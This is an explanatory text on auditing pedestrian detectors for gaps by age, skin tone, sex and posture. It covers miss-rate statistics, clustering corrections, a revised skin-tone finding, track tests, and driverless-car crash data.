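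In a simulator, the auditor can change one feature and keep the street and the weather the same. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* filled a simulated town with one type of pedestrian at a time and raised the fog in steps from 0% to 100%. The simulator offered only 50 pedestrian models, nearly all with only the face and hands uncovered. The comparison of skin tones used one model for each tone and found little difference between them, but this is weak evidence about people in shorts and T-shirts, whose skin is more visible.

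Track tests cover the brakes as well as the detector. IIHS drove three car models at 25 miles an hour towards an adult dummy, varying the dummy's clothing and the street lighting. Such a test needs a reference condition, and AAA, the American motoring organisation, typically uses a dummy in ordinary non-reflective clothing. To compare ages, the auditor has to keep the clothing the same. In the standard IIHS test, for example, the child and adult dummies both wear black shirts and blue trousers. The weakness of track tests is that they use a few dummies to represent all pedestrians.

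Operating records show what happened on the road. Earlier IIHS research found that automatic braking for pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but made almost no difference on dark roads, a failure that daylight tests would not have revealed. But crashes are rare, and when the system fails to detect a pedestrian but the car doesn't hit them, there is no crash report. The detector's log omits these pedestrians too, because it lists only what the detector found. An auditor with access to a fleet's video can have people mark everyone visible in a random sample of it, then compare their marks with the log.

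### Deciding in advance what counts as a detection

The detector's box around a person rarely matches the annotators' box exactly, so auditors usually compare the two by intersection over union, which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. A person normally counts as detected if this figure is at least 0.5 and the confidence score reaches the decision threshold.

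The rule can count a small person as missed for an error that would not matter with a larger one. Suppose an adult's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the figure is 0.6 and the adult counts as detected. With the same 10-pixel error for a child whose box is 20 by 50, the boxes share 500 pixels and together cover 1,500. The figure is 0.33, so the child counts as missed, although a car might well brake for both. To find out how much of a gap comes from the rule, the auditor can repeat the count with a looser threshold, such as 0.3.

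A stricter rule can instead widen the measured gap. Wilson and colleagues scored eight detectors by average precision, which combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. With a required overlap of 0.5, the average score was 92.0% for people with lighter skin and 91.4% for people with darker skin. With 0.75, the scores were 67.1% and 55.9%. They also noted that the "person" boxes in their test images often included umbrellas and suitcases, while those in the detectors' training images generally did not. A strict rule may therefore partly measure differences in how the two sets of boxes were drawn.

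The best decision threshold for an audit is the one at which the car brakes. If the developer won't disclose it, the auditor can report results at several thresholds, as Khoshkdahan and colleagues did with 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The overlap rule and the thresholds belong in a written plan dated before the test, because anyone who chooses them afterwards can pick the combination that shows the smallest gap between groups.

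The auditor should also plan how to control for distance, light and occlusion. They can collect images under similar conditions for both groups, or compare the groups separately within each condition. Separate comparisons quickly leave too few people in each condition. Wilson and colleagues had 100 people with darker skin in their test images, but only 15 in images taken at night. With 15 people, one more miss raises the miss rate by almost 7 percentage points.

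### Calculating the gap

For the 2,000 adults and 200 children, the main measures are:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Miss-rate difference | 15% − 5% | 10 percentage points |
| Miss-rate ratio | 15% ÷ 5% | 3 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 85% − 95% | −10 percentage points |
| 95% interval for the difference | 10 ± 1.96 × 2.57 | about 5 to 15 points |
| Two-proportion z-test | 10 ÷ 1.75 | z = 5.7 |
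| Cohen's h | 2 × (arcsin √0.15 − arcsin √0.05) | 0.34 |

The difference in miss rates gives the number of extra misses, here 10 for every 100 children, while the ratio compares one child's risk with one adult's. Miss rates of 1% and 3% also have a ratio of 3, but with only two extra misses per 100 children. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts failures or successes. The detector misses children three times as often as adults but finds them 0.89 times as often (85% ÷ 95%), which makes the disparity look much smaller. This choice matters for legal tests that compare success rates, such as the American four-fifths rule.

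The equal opportunity difference is the gap in detection rates, so it has the same size as the gap in miss rates. Authors define its sign differently. *Bias Behind the Wheel* subtracts the adults' detection rate from the children's, so a negative number means children are detected less often. Khoshkdahan and colleagues subtract miss rates, and a positive number means the less common group is missed more often.

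The 95% interval shows how precisely the sample measures the gap. It comes from the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true value:

SE = √(0.05 × 0.95/2,000 + 0.15 × 0.85/200) = 0.0257, or 2.57 points

If auditors repeated the study many times with new people, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true gap. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small sample of 200 children. Adding 18,000 more adults would hardly narrow the interval, but adding 400 more children would narrow it from about 5 points either side to about 3. Wilson and colleagues had data on 387 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin. Using a cautious formula, they estimated that confirming a 5-point gap in average precision would take about 12,000 and 4,000 respectively.

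The two-proportion z-test gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the detector's true miss rate were the same for both groups. Together, the groups have 130 misses among 2,200 people, or 5.9%. If that were the true rate for both groups, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.059 × 0.941 × (1/2,000 + 1/200)), or 1.75 points. The observed gap is 5.7 times the standard error, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 100 million. Auditors usually call a result significant if the probability is below 1 in 20.

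### When a significant gap is trivial

A large enough sample makes almost any gap statistically significant. Suppose a detector misses 5.0% of people in one group and 5.2% in another, with 100,000 people in each. The z-statistic is 2.03, just above the usual cutoff of 1.96, although the gap is one fiftieth as large as the one between adults and children. Khoshkdahan and colleagues had almost 195,000 pedestrians in their sample, so they also reported Cohen's h, which does not grow with sample size. For the gap between 5.0% and 5.2%, h is 0.009, compared with 0.34 in the main example.

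Cohen's h gives more weight to gaps near 0% or 100%. A rise from 5% to 15% has an h of 0.34, while a rise from 45% to 55% has an h of 0.20. By Cohen's benchmarks, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels are loose conventions, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues described values from 0.2 upwards as a medium to high impact when they compared postures. The labels also don't measure the harm a miss does to a person. An h of 0.34 falls between small and medium, even if it means that a detector misses children three times as often as adults. Even the gap of 0.2 percentage points would mean 2,000 extra misses in every million encounters, so a fleet operator could reasonably want to fix it.

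### Why people in the same image are not independent

The interval and the z-test assume that the results for the 2,200 people are independent. But people in the same image share the same light, rain on the lens and often obstructions such as a parked van. If the detector misses one child in a group crossing together, it is more likely to miss the others. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the same problem with patients who share a medical practice. The more alike the members of each cluster are, the closer the effective sample size comes to the number of clusters (here, images).

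A rough correction multiplies the variance, which is the square of the standard error, by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of people per image. ICC, the intra-cluster correlation, is 0 if one person's result doesn't help predict the results of others in the image, and 1 if the detector always finds all of them or none. Suppose the adults and the children appear in separate images, five people to an image, so the 200 children come from only 40 images. *Glycaemic control for patients with severe acute brain injury*, a plan for a review of clinical trials, assumes an ICC of 0.1 where nobody has reported one. With that value, the design effect is 1.4 and the interval widens from 5–15 points to about 4–16 points.

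People in one photograph may well be more alike than patients in one clinic, so the auditor can calculate how high the ICC would have to be for the result to stop being significant. *Resource allocation under uncertainty and equity constraints in Parkinson's disease care* did this for hospital records that did not show which stays belonged to the same patient. In the example, the interval would reach zero at an ICC of about 0.73, so the gap would remain significant unless clustering were very strong.

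An auditor who has the images can use the bootstrap instead of guessing the ICC. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the old one. In the example, the auditor draws 440 images at random from the 440, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. The auditor then calculates the gap and repeats the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The auditor must draw whole images, because drawing people one by one would repeat the original mistake. With video, the unit should be larger still, because neighbouring frames are nearly alike. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026), a study of medical images, checked its results by resampling whole video sequences for this reason. If the same people appear in many images, as in PMMA's car park, the auditor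 also has to resample people. *Passable for Whom?* (Maia, Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), a study of how users of mobility aids judged photographs of pavements, resampled both people and images.

The correction can be large. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard errors for language models' scores on a reading test tripled after accounting for the many questions that shared each passage. If the same happened in the pedestrian example, the interval would run from about −5 to 25 points, and the auditor could no longer rule out that the detector works equally well for adults and children.

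### Whether to adjust for size

Children are smaller than adults, so an engineer may want to compare only figures of the same height in the image. Suppose the auditor divides the sample at 60 pixels:

| Height in the image | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 pixels | 60 of 400 (15%) | 27 of 150 (18%) |
| 60 pixels or more | 40 of 1,600 (2.5%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| Everyone | 100 of 2,000 (5%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |

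Three quarters of the children are under 60 pixels tall. If the same were true of the adults, their miss rate would be 0.75 × 15% + 0.25 × 2.5%, or 11.9%. The difference in height therefore accounts for about 6.9 of the 10 points, and 3.1 remain. The 95% interval for the remainder, before any correction for clustering, is about −2.4 to 8.7 points, so this sample cannot show whether the detector also misses children more often for reasons other than height.

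This is useful to the engineer, who now has reason to try a sharper camera first. But a developer that published only the 3.1 points would leave out most of the danger. Whether to adjust for distance is easier to decide. The auditor should adjust for it if the children stood farther away only because of how the auditor chose the images. But if children on real streets tend to come into view later than adults, the difference is part of their risk and belongs in the main result.

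Some common filters unintentionally adjust for size. *Bias Behind the Wheel* follows the common practice of testing only people who are at least 50 pixels tall and mostly or fully visible, partly because annotators can label them with confidence. With the camera in the previous section, an adult of 1.75 metres meets the height limit up to 35 metres away, but a child of 1.1 metres meets it only up to 22 metres. In the example, the filter would keep every such adult and remove practically every such child, leaving mostly taller children, who are easier to find. Excluding people who are partly hidden has a similar effect, because a parked car that covers an adult to the waist may cover a small child almost completely. An auditor who wants to measure risk should set the limits in metres and include partly hidden people, even if that means fewer reliable labels.

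### False alarms and averages

A false alarm in pedestrian detection can't be assigned to an age group or skin tone, because no person is there. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore did not use the average odds difference, a common measure that combines the gap in detection rates with the gap in false-alarm rates. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* tried to solve the problem by keeping only images in which everyone had the same skin tone, so that any false alarm in an image could count towards that tone. On these images, results on most measures were better for people with darker skin, the reverse of the result for the full collection. The filter had changed which scenes were in the test, so the comparison of false alarms relied on a less representative sample. Face recognition doesn't have this difficulty, since a false match involves a real person whose group the auditor can record.

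Averaging the gap over several detectors can also mislead, because a car that runs one of them has that detector's gap rather than the average. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the gap between skin tones averaged 0.44 points over eight detectors. Three of the detectors missed people with lighter skin significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points. Three others missed people with darker skin more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points, but not significantly.

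Averaging over conditions can also hide a reversal. On an unlit road, the Mazda CX-5 in the IIHS tests cut its speed by 53% for a dummy in a reflective jacket and by 30% for one in black. Under the brightest street lighting, it cut its speed by 62% for the jacket and 84% for black. The average over the three light levels suggests that the jacket helps, but a pedestrian under the brightest lighting would have been safer in black.

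Testing many detectors does not make up for testing them on few people. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* compared 33 detectors on the same 589 pedestrians, of whom about 41 were children. Its statistical test used each detector's miss rate as one observation, so a significant result means detectors in general did worse on those children. How well the result applies to other children depends on how typical those children were.

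### What an audit report must disclose

Readers need enough detail to recalculate the result and to judge where it applies. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* is a good model of candour. It states that one person labelled everyone, that the photographs did not come from driving, and that real cars often use lidar as well as cameras. An audit report should include at least:

- the harm and the error that the audit concerns, and the exact version of the detector, including any compression
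- where the images came from, when and how the auditor chose them, and how many people from each group the auditor excluded and why
- the instructions to annotators, the number of annotators, their agreement for each label, and how often they answered "cannot tell"
- the overlap rule, the decision thresholds and the date on which the auditor fixed them
- the number of people, images and misses for each group, since nobody can check a percentage without them
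- the gap before and after any adjustment for size, distance, light or occlusion
- every comparison the auditor made, including those that showed no gap, with separate results for each detector
- what the margins of error cover. The ones that Wilson and colleagues printed reflect only differences between repeated training runs, as they point out, and not the small number of people in the test
- the units and the direction of subtraction. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* gives its average age gap as "0.04 percentage points", but its miss rates are fractions of 1, so the gap is really 4 points
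- who paid for the audit, and whether the developer could see or change the report before publication

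## What audits of pedestrian detectors have found

Audits of pedestrian detectors have consistently found that these systems miss children more often than adults. Results on skin tone conflict, and the best-known figure disappeared when the researchers revised their study. Almost all the evidence comes from openly available research models tested on photographs or in a simulator, because carmakers do not publish the details of their detection software. Failing to detect a pedestrian in a photograph also does not necessarily mean that a car would hit that person.

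### Children and adults

In 2019, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* compared 33 detectors on one collection of street photographs. Of these, 27 missed children more often than adults, including all 24 with overall miss rates below 30%. The gap averaged 4 percentage points across all 33 detectors and 7 points across those 24. The most accurate detector missed children almost twice as often as adults. These figures are rough, because only about 41 of the people in the test were children.

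Most of the detectors were also older types, and only two were deep neural networks, which now dominate the field. Their average gap was 11 points, the widest of any classifier type in the comparison, but two detectors are too few to establish a pattern.

*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested eight neural-network detectors on 8,311 images from four collections of street scenes. Four of the detectors find many kinds of object, and four (ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and PRNet) specialise in pedestrians. The age labels covered 19,524 adults but only 591 children. *Bias Behind the Wheel* is a later version of the same study.

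| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.64% | 42.47% | 29.83 | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | 14.36% | 44.33% | 29.97 | 3.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.24% | 26.06% | 20.82 | 5.0 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.12% | 26.57% | 21.44 | 5.2 |
| ALFNet | 36.62% | 53.47% | 16.85 | 1.5 |
| CSP | 37.74% | 50.42% | 12.68 | 1.3 |
| MGAN | 33.58% | 46.53% | 12.95 | 1.4 |
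| PRNet | 44.69% | 61.25% | 16.56 | 1.4 |
| Average | 23.75% | 43.89% | 20.14 | 1.8 |

Overall, every detector missed children significantly more often than adults. The miss rate for children was higher in all 32 combinations of detector and collection, and the difference was significant in 30.

A detector with a smaller gap between adults and children can miss more children. CSP has the smallest gap in the table but misses half of all children, while Faster R-CNN has a wider gap and misses about a quarter. A company that chose CSP because it treats the two groups more equally would put more children at risk, and far more adults. Similarly, the most accurate detector in the 2019 audit had a very wide age gap but still found more children than the runner-up, so it could have been the best choice for a carmaker. The choice is harder when one detector finds the most people overall and another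 finds the most children.

### How much of the age gap comes from size

Li and colleagues attributed the age gap to the small size of children in images. They plotted the sizes of the boxes around children and adults, and around people the detectors missed and people they found. Children and missed people both tended to have smaller boxes. This makes size a plausible cause, but it does not show how much of the 20-point gap size explains. To measure that, the researchers would have had to compare children with adults of the same height in the image.

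A simulation comes closer to such a comparison. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* tested DETR, a transformer-based detector, and scored it by average recall, the share of people it found, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. In clear weather, scores for simulated pedestrians of different body sizes differed by up to 9.45 points, compared with up to 4.71 points between women and men. The researchers also compared the detector's confidence in children and adults at three distances and found no gap at the closest distance.

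The researchers defined distance by the area of the box, so children and adults in the "closer" category were about the same size in the image. That supports size as the main cause. But the confidence scores covered only people the detector found. A detector could give equal scores to the nearby children and adults it finds and still miss more of the children.

Other evidence suggests that size may not fully explain the age gap. The 2019 audit left out distant and heavily hidden figures, partly to separate the effect of age from that of small boxes, and the gap remained. Li and colleagues likewise counted only people at least 50 pixels tall. However, an adult in such a sample may be 200 pixels tall and a child 80, so these filters only partly separate the effects of age and size.

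*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* suggested two further causes. Detectors may have learned mainly what adults look like, and children run, play and bend down more than adults. A later study of posture by Khoshkdahan and colleagues gives the second idea little support, because detectors missed people standing with their legs straight and together more often than people with bent or spread legs. The researchers did not measure crouching or sitting separately, so unusual postures could still contribute.

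Size probably accounts for a large part of the age gap, but none of these studies measured how much. Li and colleagues have released their labels, so another team could calculate miss rates for children and adults within narrow height bands. With 591 children, some bands would contain very few.

### Early results on skin tone

Wilson and colleagues published the first of these skin-tone audits in 2019. They tested eight detectors on 387 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin. Average precision, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, was 59.2% for lighter skin and 54.6% for darker skin. Most of the gap came from the stricter thresholds.

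The researchers then repeated the test on a larger set of images from the same driving collection. Other developers train on these images, but the eight detectors were trained on a different collection and had not seen them. With 2,724 people with lighter skin and 789 with darker skin, the gap reversed, with scores of 56.2% for lighter skin and 57.6% for darker skin.

Wilson and colleagues found that partly hidden people strongly affected the result. Without them, the detectors scored 60.6% for lighter skin and 59.6% for darker skin. The researchers write in the main text that the disparity persists in the larger set, but their appendix tables show it only after partly hidden people are removed. The filter was reasonable to try because hidden people are harder to detect and may be more common in one group. But the researchers thought of it after seeing an unexpected result, so the remaining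 1-point gap is weak evidence. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, the average score was higher for darker skin with or without the filter.

### A skin-tone result that changed

The first version of the study by Li and colleagues, an August 2023 preprint titled *Dark-skin individuals are at more risk on the street*, reported that detectors' miss rate was 7.52 points higher for people with darker skin than for people with lighter skin. In the revised version, the miss rate is on average 0.44 points higher for people with lighter skin.

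Both versions report dry-weather results separately, and these show where the change occurred. In the first version, the dry-weather gap was 7.36 points, close to the overall gap.

| Detector | First version: lighter skin missed | First version: darker skin missed | Revised version: lighter skin missed | Revised version: darker skin missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.50% | 33.68% | 4.19% | 3.47% |
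| RetinaNet | 8.77% | 33.16% | 6.56% | 3.81% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.74% | 2.95% | 4.59% | 2.60% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.04% | 2.78% | 3.93% | 2.60% |
| ALFNet | 34.66% | 36.98% | 34.90% | 36.92% |
| CSP | 52.90% | 57.12% | 53.05% | 57.02% |
| MGAN | 44.48% | 47.92% | 44.68% | 47.83% |
| PRNet | 51.59% | 52.95% | 51.99% | 52.86% |
| Average | 26.08% | 33.44% | 25.49% | 25.89% |

YOLOX and RetinaNet account for nearly all of the difference. They missed a third of the people with darker skin in the first version, but in the revised version they missed fewer than 4% of them and missed people with lighter skin slightly more often. The results for the other six detectors barely changed. In dry weather, those six missed people with darker skin more often than people with lighter skin, by an average of 1.2 percentage points in the first version and 1.1 in the revised one.

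The revised paper neither mentions the earlier result nor explains the change. The change probably came from how the researchers ran or scored YOLOX and RetinaNet, because substantial changes to the skin-tone labels or the choice of images would probably have altered the figures for the other detectors too.

The revised results may come from stronger versions of these two models, since both also missed far fewer adults than before. YOLOX's miss rate for adults in dry weather fell from 28.3% to 10.5%. But a better model alone would not easily explain why the miss rate fell by about 30 points for people with darker skin and only about 2 points for people with lighter skin. An error in processing some of the images could produce that pattern, though the revised paper does not confirm one.

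A significance test could not have caught such an error, because it doesn't check whether the recorded results are correct. With hundreds of people in each group, a gap of 27 points is far too large to be chance, so it would be statistically significant whether the detector or a mistake in the auditor's code caused it.

Another warning sign was that Faster R-CNN missed 3% of people with darker skin in the same images in which YOLOX missed 34%. Li and colleagues originally attributed the gap to a weakness of one-stage detectors, which find and classify people in a single pass, and advised developers to consider the type of detector when trying to reduce skin-tone bias. That explanation was possible, but the obvious way to check it was to look at the people whom only YOLOX and RetinaNet had missed, and to run both models again with separate code.

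Earlier results also gave reason to doubt the new finding. The numbers of people with skin-tone labels, 2,724 and 789, exactly match those in the larger set that Wilson and colleagues used. At the same overlap of 0.5, all eight detectors they tested scored higher for darker skin. Their results made such a large gap surprising but could not disprove it, because Wilson and colleagues had not tested YOLOX or RetinaNet.

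The original figure is still in circulation. King's College London's 2023 press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists*, reported that detection was "just over 7.5% more accurate" for people with lighter skin and named the shortage of people with darker skin in training images as a major cause. The release carries no correction, although the revised study does not find that gap. In 2024, *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* cited the study's first version for the claim that older detectors are more likely to miss people with darker skin. The revised paper itself still lists significant bias across "age and skin tone groups" as its first finding, then reports the gap of 0.44 points in the next item.

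The revised paper still reports the finding about children, with an age gap of 20.14 points, compared with almost 20% in the press release.

### What darkness and fog change

The press release also stated that the bias against people with darker skin increases significantly in low light. Later results do not support this. In the revised study by Li and colleagues, detectors at night missed 47.17% of people with lighter skin and 44.01% of people with darker skin. Wilson and colleagues had found better results for darker skin at night, though with only 15 people in that group. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, DETR performed about equally well for lighter and darker skin in photographs annotators had marked as dimly lit.

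Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite Wilson and colleagues as finding that precision was 2.8% lower for people with darker skin in low light. In the original paper, 2.8 points is the gap for one detector across day and night combined. At night, that detector scored higher for darker skin (50.8%) than for lighter skin (43.3%).

Darkness appears to make pedestrian detectors miss women more than it makes them miss men. In the study by Li and colleagues, detectors missed 17.24% of men and 17.32% of women by day. At night, they missed 33.20% of men and 36.57% of women, a gap of 3.37 points. All eight detectors missed women more often than men at night, and the difference was significant for six. The gap also grew as image contrast fell.

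Most of the night images come from one European collection, in which the researchers labelled 1,265 men and 1,318 women. Daytime images from the same collection showed no significant difference between men and women, so the kind of street is unlikely to be the cause of the gap at night. But the researchers did not check whether women at night wore darker clothes or stood farther from the camera. The 2019 audit also found miss rates about 1 point higher for women on average, but that difference was not significant and the audit did not compare day with night.

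Li and colleagues concluded that low light worsens the bias against children too. The gap between the miss rates for children and adults grew from 22.45 percentage points by day to 25.48 at night. But the miss rate for adults doubled at night, so detectors went from missing children 2.2 times as often as adults to 1.7 times as often. The night-time sample of children is also small. Every miss rate reported for it corresponds to a whole number of children out of 71, so the 3-point increase amounts to about two children. Detection is worse at night for both groups, but these data cannot show that night widens the age gap.

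Rain made little difference to the age gap, which was 21.28 points in dry weather and 21.57 points in wet weather. The collections contained too few images of fog or snow for a comparison.

*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* tested fog in its simulator and found that the largest gap between body sizes shrank from 9.45 points in clear air to 3.24 points at 75% fog, then rose to 4.95 points in the thickest fog. The detector found fewer people of every size as the fog thickened, so the smaller gap does not mean that fog is safer for children.

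### Posture and hidden limbs

The posture audit by Khoshkdahan and colleagues is by far the largest of these studies, with 194,909 pedestrians. They tested eight detectors, including three versions of YOLOv12, a general-purpose detector from 2025. The table gives the average gaps at a confidence threshold of 0.25, at which the detectors missed 22.47% of people overall.

| People missed more often | Compared with | Gap (points) |
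|---|---|---|
| Straight legs, close together | Bent or spread legs | 6.8 |
| Straight elbows | A bent elbow | 4.9 |
| Side-on to the car | Facing the car | 3.0 |
| Side-on to the car | Facing away | 6.3 |
| Hip, knee or ankle hidden | Same joint visible | 21.1 |
| Shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden | Same joint visible | 12.2 |
| Eye, ear or nose hidden | Same feature visible | 4.7 |

The gaps for hidden hips, knees and ankles are about as large as the age gap that Li and colleagues found. They matter most where parked cars line a road, because a parked car hides the legs of someone about to step out and leaves the head and shoulders visible. The gap for people side-on to the approaching car depends on the detector. Two of the three YOLOv12 versions missed side-on people about as often as people facing the car.

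A shortage of examples does not readily explain all these differences. The detectors more often missed people with straight, close legs, who made up 38.9% of the sample, but they also more often missed people with straight elbows, who made up 74.7%. These shares describe the test images, though, and the detectors learned from other collections, where the proportions may differ.

Size does not explain the posture gaps either. When the researchers included only people more than 110 pixels tall, every gap stayed in the same direction and the averages changed by less than 1.5 points. The age gap still needs this kind of check, as the posture result cannot be assumed to hold for children.

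Detectors with lower miss rates generally had smaller gaps, and Cascade R-CNN had both the lowest overall miss rate and the smallest average gap. But a smaller gap did not always mean better detection. Further training on pedestrian images reduced one YOLOv12 version's gap for a hidden left ankle from 32.7 to 20.9 points at the 0.25 threshold, but raised its overall miss rate from 19.8% to 22.9%. The gap therefore narrowed partly because the detector missed more people whose left ankle was visible.

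### Which gaps recur across studies

The age gap is the most consistent finding. It appears with old and new kinds of detector, in several collections of photographs and in a simulator. Its size varies from 4 points on average in the 2019 audit to 20 points in the study by Li and colleagues, so neither figure should be treated as typical.

The evidence on skin tone does not support a general claim in either direction. The result depends on the detector, the overlap rule, the treatment of partly hidden people and, in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, which photographs the researchers kept. The samples were often too small to reveal a modest gap, so the studies do not show that detectors work equally well for everyone. The studies by Wilson and colleagues and by Li and colleagues relied partly on the same people, so their results are not fully independent.

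The gap against women at night was consistent across eight detectors but comes from a single study. The posture gaps also come from one study, though a much larger one. None of these audits measured miss rates for people who use wheelchairs or white canes.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to cars on the road. Jie Zhang, who worked on the study by Li and colleagues, argued in the King's College London release that carmakers usually build on the same open-source systems and so almost certainly have the same problems. That inference is more plausible for age than for skin tone. All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, so a carmaker that built on any of them would have reason to expect an age gap and test for it. The detectors differed in which skin-tone group they missed more often, so a carmaker could not predict the direction of a gap without testing its own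 system.

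## From missed detections to injuries, and how to judge the distribution

The audits of pedestrian detectors counted misses in single images, but a miss endangers someone only if it persists until the car can no longer stop. Repeated images, other sensors and cautious driving can prevent that, but they may not help every group equally.

### Why one missed image rarely matters

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour takes just under 0.6 seconds to go from 30 metres to 22 metres away from a child. A camera that takes 20 images a second records about a dozen images in that time. Suppose the detector misses children in 15% of images and adults in 5%, and the car brakes as soon as it detects someone. If misses are independent, the chance of missing a child in ten images in a row is 0.15^10, or about 6 in a billion. For an adult it is 0.05^10, or about 1 in 10 trillion. The child's risk is then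 59,049 times the adult's, but both are so small that the ratio has no practical importance.

Misses are not independent, because whatever hides a child in one image usually hides them in the next. At the opposite extreme from independence, the detector finds the same 85% of children in all ten images and misses the other 15% in all ten, so the chance of a persistent miss stays at 15% despite the extra images.

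Real detectors fall between these extremes. Suppose 2% of children are so well hidden that the detector misses them in every image, and it misses each of the others at random in 13.3% of images. The miss rate per image is about 15%, but the chance of a persistent miss is about 2%. Another group with the same 15% miss rate per image could have a persistent miss rate of 10%. To compare the two groups, an auditor needs video and has to count the people the detector keeps missing until the car is too close to stop.

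### What other sensors and cautious planning add

A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. If lidar misses 10% of the children whom the camera persistently misses, the chance of missing a child falls from 2% with the camera alone to 0.2% with both sensors. If a parked van blocks both sensors, lidar might miss 80% of those children, and the chance falls only to 1.6%.

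Waymo's driverless taxis, which run in several US cities, use cameras, lidar and radar. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar records three-dimensional shape, cameras read signs and colours, and radar tracks speed through rain, fog or dust. A separate safety system checks each of the driving software's proposed paths against physical limits and traffic laws. That check would protect a child the driving software missed only if it had its own evidence that the child was there.

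The software that plans the car's movements can also compensate for a weak detection. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes a car that is 90% confident that a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead, estimates a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and is 98% certain that its blind spot is clear. The chance that she is there and runs out is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, while the chance of another vehicle in the blind spot is 2%. If the two possible collisions would be equally bad, the car should change lanes.

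If the detector were only 40% confident because the pedestrian was a child, the first figure would fall to 28%, and the car should still change lanes. It should stay in its lane only if confidence fell below about 3%. A planner that uses probabilities can therefore treat two people alike even when the detector has much lower confidence for one of them. But if the detector discards every mark that scores below 0.5, the planner never receives the 40% detection.

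### From a persistent miss to an injury

The steps combine in a formula:

expected injuries = encounters × chance of a persistent miss × chance of injury given that miss

An encounter here means that a person comes close enough to the car's path that the car has to respond. In the invented figures below, every collision counts as an injury.

| | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 900,000 | 100,000 |
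| Chance of a persistent miss | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Chance of a collision given that miss | 1 in 10 | 1 in 8 |
| Chance of a collision per encounter | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Expected collisions | 9 | 5 |

The car hits fewer children than adults only because it encounters far fewer of them. In each encounter, a child is five times as likely to be hit as an adult. This difference is not visible in the fleet's overall rate of 1.4 collisions per 100,000 encounters, which is close to the adult rate. Most of the difference comes from the detector, which persistently misses children four times as often as adults. The rest arises after the miss, for instance because children move less predictably.

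Even with a known number of encounters, 14 collisions give only a rough estimate of the fivefold difference. An exact 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.3 to 17. Crash records can therefore confirm a large difference in risk between groups only after enough people have been hit.

The formula covers only injuries that follow a missed detection. A car can also injure a child it has detected if it wrongly predicts where the child will go. People with the same chance of being in a collision can also have different chances of dying. Goodall cited figures for vehicle passengers in which a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old.

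### What track tests of whole cars found

In IIHS's January 2025 track tests, the Honda CR-V hit the adult dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 hit it in 88%. The Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one run. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed under any of the three levels of street lighting.

This looks much more like a persistent miss than chance. The cars had many chances to detect the dummy as they approached, and the strips appear to have caused them to fail every time. David Kidd, who led the study, said that moving strips help drivers recognise a person but probably confused the cars' sensors. The tests cannot show whether the detector failed to find the dummy or later software rejected the detection.

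Road workers and emergency crews are most exposed to this weakness because they wear similar strips. Their real risk is uncertain, because their clothing is usually orange or yellow and the test outfit was black. These cars also have human drivers, who might brake when the system doesn't.

The Honda had earned the second-best grade, "advanced", in the institute's standard night-time test, which uses a single outfit. A good grade with that outfit therefore did not guarantee good performance with another. The Forester's results show that a production car could handle all four outfits at 25 miles an hour.

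AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reported rapid progress overall in the motoring organisation's own tests. Systems avoided the pedestrian at night in 60% of tests in 2025, compared with none in 2019. High-visibility clothing improved avoidance at night in some cases but led to a complete loss of detection in others. Like the IIHS clothing study, these tests used only an adult dummy, so neither shows whether children benefit from the improvement.

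### What the crash records of driverless cars show

The best crash data for driverless cars come from Waymo, whose taxis had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company compares its number of crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The table counts crashes in which anyone was injured, regardless of fault.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
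|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The human figures are adjusted upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. Without that adjustment, human drivers would be expected to have about 63 pedestrian crashes, and Waymo's 7 would still be 89% fewer. The reduction was smaller for motorcyclists than for pedestrians, but the difference could be due to chance, since Waymo had only 8 crashes with motorcyclists and 7 with pedestrians.

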